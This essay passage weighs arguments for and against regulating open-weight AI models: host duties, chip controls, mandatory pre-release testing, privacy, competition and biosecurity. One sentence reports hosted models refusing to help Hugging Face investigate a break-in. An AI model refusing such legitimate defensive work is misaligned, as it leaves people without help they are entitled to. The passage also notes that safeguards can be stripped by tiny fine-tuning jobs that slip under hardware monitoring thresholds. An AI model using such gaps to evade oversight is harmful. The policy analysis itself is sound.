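Few people support every part of this approach. Stout wants companies that sell access to models to police that access, but he would abandon chip export controls. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports strict chip controls and opposes a ban on open weights, but wants mandatory safety tests before release. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council asks regulators to focus on "conduct, not code".

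The best-known defence of open weights is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which more than 230 companies and organisations have signed, according to Lawfare. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still reject prohibition, and they propose no duties for hosts.

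| Who | Rules for hosts | Chip controls | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and its co-signatories | None proposed | None proposed | Favour testing, but ask for no mandate |
| Stout | Hosts should police access | Would abandon export controls | None proposed |
| Atlantic Council | Enforce existing fraud laws | For prohibited organisations | Shared standards with allies |
| Anthropic | Action against large-scale distillation | Strict, for China | Mandatory for all capable models |
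| MacCarthy | Clouds and download sites must drop models that fail | No position | Mandatory, with a ban on failures |
| Just Security | None proposed | No position | A condition of entering the market |
| *The Open Weight Paradox* | Legal liability | Monitoring built into chips | One safeguard among several |

None of them wants to ban all open-weight models. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that nobody admits to leading the side against open weights. Senator Hawley's bill and the House committees' proposals target Chinese models, not open weights in general. The main dispute is therefore whether a government may stop a particular release because of what tests show the model can do, and arguments against a general ban don't address it.

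### Harm in use

A model harms nobody while it is only a file on a disk. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, develops this point in *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if someone has given the agent the necessary access. If the hospital in the earlier example let an agent change patients' records without approval, the hospital, not the model's developer, made that choice. Likewise, Buytaert says, the Drupal project is not responsible when a fraudster builds a website with its code.

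But laws often apply before anyone uses a product. Buytaert himself compares AI to cars. Manufacturers must meet safety standards before anyone drives a car, drivers need licences, and bars can lose their licences. He would similarly spread duties among developers, users, sites that distribute models, and companies that build products. The first premise is true, but it does not rule out duties on developers too.

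A defender could reply that a general-purpose model has too many uses for a regulator to assess. This is why Buytaert gave up his earlier idea of approving software the way regulators approve drugs, which have only a few intended uses. The reply works against a scheme that tries to approve every use, but it is less convincing against a test for a few extreme abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen.

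### Lawful users and the last chance to act

A congressional ban on Chinese open-weight models would stop Airbnb from using Qwen, but it would not stop a criminal gang. Amodei opposes such a ban because bad actors are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who downloads them, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

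In *The Open Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to Brazil's Federal District, compares weights to encryption software, which the US government tried and failed to contain in the 1990s. He expects restrictions to push people towards channels that nobody monitors. As evidence, he cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is fairly weak support, because those employees were breaking company rules, not a law against downloading weights.

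MacCarthy likens this argument to one made by opponents of gun control. He points out that most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights of an outlawed model, or a company such as Amazon to run it, and both are subject to American law. Outlawed models would still circulate underground, but ordinary users would rarely look for them there. He is probably right about casual misusers and about models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run without renting machines, but he is less convincing about a 15-gigabyte model, which fits on a memory stick.

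The second premise has a more serious problem, because it covers only models already published. Before publication, the same fact supports regulating publication, since one identifiable company holds the file and a rule does not have to bind millions of strangers. If a model is too dangerous to publish, the last good chance to stop it is before release.

Buytaert, a firm supporter of open weights, would let a government block a release to prevent catastrophic harm. The government would need clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier to cause than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking the release would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

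His second condition is reasonable but easy to abuse. An American developer could always claim that a Chinese rival would soon publish something similar, and the rival could make the same claim about the American developer in Beijing. Even if both were right, a delay of several months could give defenders time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues instead put the burden on those who favor release, supporting openness where people can responsibly manage the risks.

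### Attackers who avoid hosts

Stout calls the companies that provide access to models the "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. He also warns that restricting open models while tolerating weak security at hosts would protect large companies from the consequences of their own failures. This is a good argument about distillation, because distillation requires a hosted model to copy. But an attacker can download a model and run it at home without using a host. Prosecutors can pursue such attackers once they find them, but police were still looking for whoever attacked the South Korean financial firms.

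Gomes has the most developed answer, which is to move the rules into the hardware. He favours a proposal called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), which would put a tamper-proof security processor in each new AI chip. The processor could prove facts about a computation, such as how large a training run was, without revealing the model or the data. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

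- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only on approved machines, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips report regularly that they comply, and lose some abilities if they stop reporting.

The first rule would miss the attack that worries Gomes most. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A job that small would fall below any practical size limit for recording. The second rule would end open weights at the frontier, because a model that can run only on approved machines and can't be copied freely hasn't really been published. Yet Gomes wants to keep open weights available to countries that can't train their own models.

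Chips without the new processor would also stay in use for years, and small models run on ordinary laptops. Gomes acknowledges that governments could use the controls to shut down research or competitors they dislike. He would therefore require several parties to authorise any shutdown, with public logs and rules that expire unless renewed. Hardware controls might eventually help with large models, but for now they would not stop attackers who host models themselves.

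### Data that stays in the building

The fourth premise is the strongest. DeepSeek's app sent prompts to China, but a copy of R1 running on a hospital's own server doesn't send them outside the hospital. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that open-weight models matter for classified or legally privileged material that must not leave a secure environment, and for work that a court may later need to audit.

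An attacker who hijacks an AI agent can make it leak data, whether the agent runs an open-weight model on a hospital's own server or is built on a closed model. Banning open-weight releases would also not protect patients whose notes pass through a hosted chatbot.

However, the premise only addresses privacy. A government could solve the problems of data location without making cyberattacks any harder. The premise is a good reason not to ban open weights on privacy grounds, but supporters of openness need other arguments when the danger is misuse.

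### Competition and concentrated power

Restricting open weights could leave a few companies in control of a technology that everyone needs. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if only groups rich enough to train the most powerful models, or ruthless enough to steal them, had access to them, those groups could become stronger than any state. Alexander frames the choice as one about property, because users can own a downloaded model but never a hosted one.

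Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs in finished products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). That figure presumably leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, so it overstates how dependent business as a whole is on these providers. Start-ups seem to rely heavily on open models. Nearly half of founders said that open-weight models powered their products, according to a survey cited in a letter of 22 July from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 others. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a handful of dominant companies could shape regulation to keep newcomers out.

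Open weights spread the ability to run a model much more widely than the ability to build one. Alexander notes that owning an open-weight model does not make its user a frontier laboratory, because training takes too much computing power. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Power can also move to whoever sells what people need to run the models. Stout describes the strategy of making one product cheap to increase demand for another, and free models increase demand for chips and servers.

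A customer with a downloaded model has more bargaining power than one without. When Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5, a foreign company with a working copy of GLM could have kept working. Users can also adapt a downloaded model to needs its developer ignores. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of speakers of minority languages, who can fine-tune a model on their own language.

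These are good reasons not to ban open weights. They count against mandatory tests only if the tests are so expensive that small developers give up. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure. The firm adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

### Defence against hacking and against disease

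The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that publishing weights lets many teams look for flaws. Stout thinks only local, open models could be cheap enough to protect billions of devices from things like scam emails, because most people won't pay $200 a month for a frontier subscription. According to Brookings, hosted models including Claude Opus and Fable refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in.

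Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders and thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. Open models can also help people attack closed ones, since a weakness found in an open model may exist in closed models too. But the letter's claim is plausible in cybersecurity. A defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw first, and a software company can send the repair to every customer in a day, even if some install it late.

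In biology, however, attack and defence are not symmetric. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would then take years, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines even under a crash programme. An open model might also help design a vaccine, but testing it, manufacturing it and vaccinating billions of people would still take time.

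Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, gives the best reply. Bioterrorist attacks have mostly failed, and the median death toll in the incidents Wikipedia lists is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small disaster first, after which governments that had ignored warnings would ban everything. He thinks preventive action is worth its political downsides only when waiting for that first disaster would be too late.

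A ban after the first attack could not recall the model the attacker used, but it could stop developers from publishing a much stronger one. Alexander's plan could therefore work if abilities grow in small steps and someone attempts an attack while models are only mildly dangerous. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so models could pass through that stage before anyone tries anything. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became more deadly, or that hacking would alarm the public first. The plan still leaves a lot to chance, and a test before release could check for the same ability directly.

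### One catastrophe against many benefits

Most releases will probably do more good than harm, but one catastrophic release could cancel the gains from all the others. The following invented example shows how much depends on the odds of a catastrophe. Suppose publishing a model brings $2 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Testing costs $50 million, catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones. The table gives the average gain or loss per model.

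| Chance that publishing causes a catastrophe | Publish without testing | Publish only if the model passes | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Gain of $1.8 billion | Gain of $1.7 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | Loss of $3 billion | Gain of $750 million | 0 |
| 1 in 200 | Loss of $48 billion | Loss of $8.3 billion | 0 |

In the first row, testing costs slightly more than it saves, which supports exempting weaker models. In the second row, even an imperfect test makes release worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. In the third row, the test misses too much, so the developer should withhold the weights.

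No one knows the real odds, and small changes in them reverse the answer. The example also counts the whole risk as new, although some of it would exist anyway if a rival published a similar model. But it shows that a large possible loss doesn't automatically justify a ban. It also shows why regulators shouldn't drop the tests after a long run of harmless releases, since fifty safe releases in a row would be unsurprising even if each had a 1 in 200 chance of disaster.

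### Who gains from each position

Both camps would profit from the rules they recommend. Nvidia and AMD, which signed the letter, sell the chips that open models run on. Other signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Together AI, rent out servers or host the models. Duties on hosts would cost many of these companies money, which may help explain why the letter contains none. CrowdStrike also signed the letter, less than three months before it linked DeepSeek's and Z.AI's models to the South Korean attacks.

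Masnick (2026) points out that Anthropic, which sells hosted models, has published no weights. He accuses it of opposing a ban while trying to outlaw whatever makes open models good. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's products, and a rich company can pay for safety tests more easily than a small team. OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, signed the letter only after their absence drew attention.

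Some of the commentators have similar ties. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection wrote the World Economic Forum article. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants governments to halt frontier development but sees no need to ban open weights. The post discloses that danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models.

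These interests are a reason for checking the claims but not for dismissing them. Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Tests can show what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals will repair their software or how many people will attempt an attack, so even a neutral tester could settle only part of the dispute.

### Country of origin or tested capability

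A ban on Chinese models would forbid a small Qwen model that summarises meetings but allow an American model that builds cyberweapons. A limit on dangerous models, based on tested capability, would do the reverse.

A model's origin is also hard to define. Schnapper-Casteras asks what a ban would mean for an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, for a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or for a derivative hosted in Europe. A capability test avoids these questions because the tester examines the model, whoever made it. The Just Security article on Chinese models calls safety rules that apply only to them a smokescreen for protectionism. It proposes admitting any model that passes tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control.

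Origin matters for some purposes. A government may reasonably refuse to buy software from a company that a rival state can pressure, and the Atlantic Council accepts this for federal purchases. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will gain military superiority through AI. That danger depends on which country has the model, and publication is irrelevant to it because a government might train the most dangerous model in secret. Chip controls aimed at China fit that concern. For misuse, his second fear, he relies on tests that apply regardless of origin.

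The Just Security article accuses Anthropic of seeking to ban Chinese models indirectly, through unproven claims of distillation. Amodei's statement doesn't support an accusation this strong, because he says banning American businesses from using these models would not reduce misuse. But his proposals would burden Chinese developers most, and Mishcon de Reya observes that worrying about the wrong state having AI is a position on national policy, not a safety argument.

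A capability rule need not mean fewer open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting leading American companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent evaluation. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set safety and performance standards, and to pay only on delivery.

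Officials with the power to block a release could still abuse it, or block too many releases out of caution. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to stop a film. A similar rule for AI would prevent officials from blocking a model by never finishing the review.

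Foreign developers remain the hardest problem, because a model that fails American tests can still reach people in other countries. Amodei says effective testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from them too. Hedlin expects an agreement to be easier if both countries publish frontier models, since each would then accept limits on its own companies. He warns that if the United States had no open models strong enough for the rules to cover, its proposal could look like an excuse to hold back China's AI industry.
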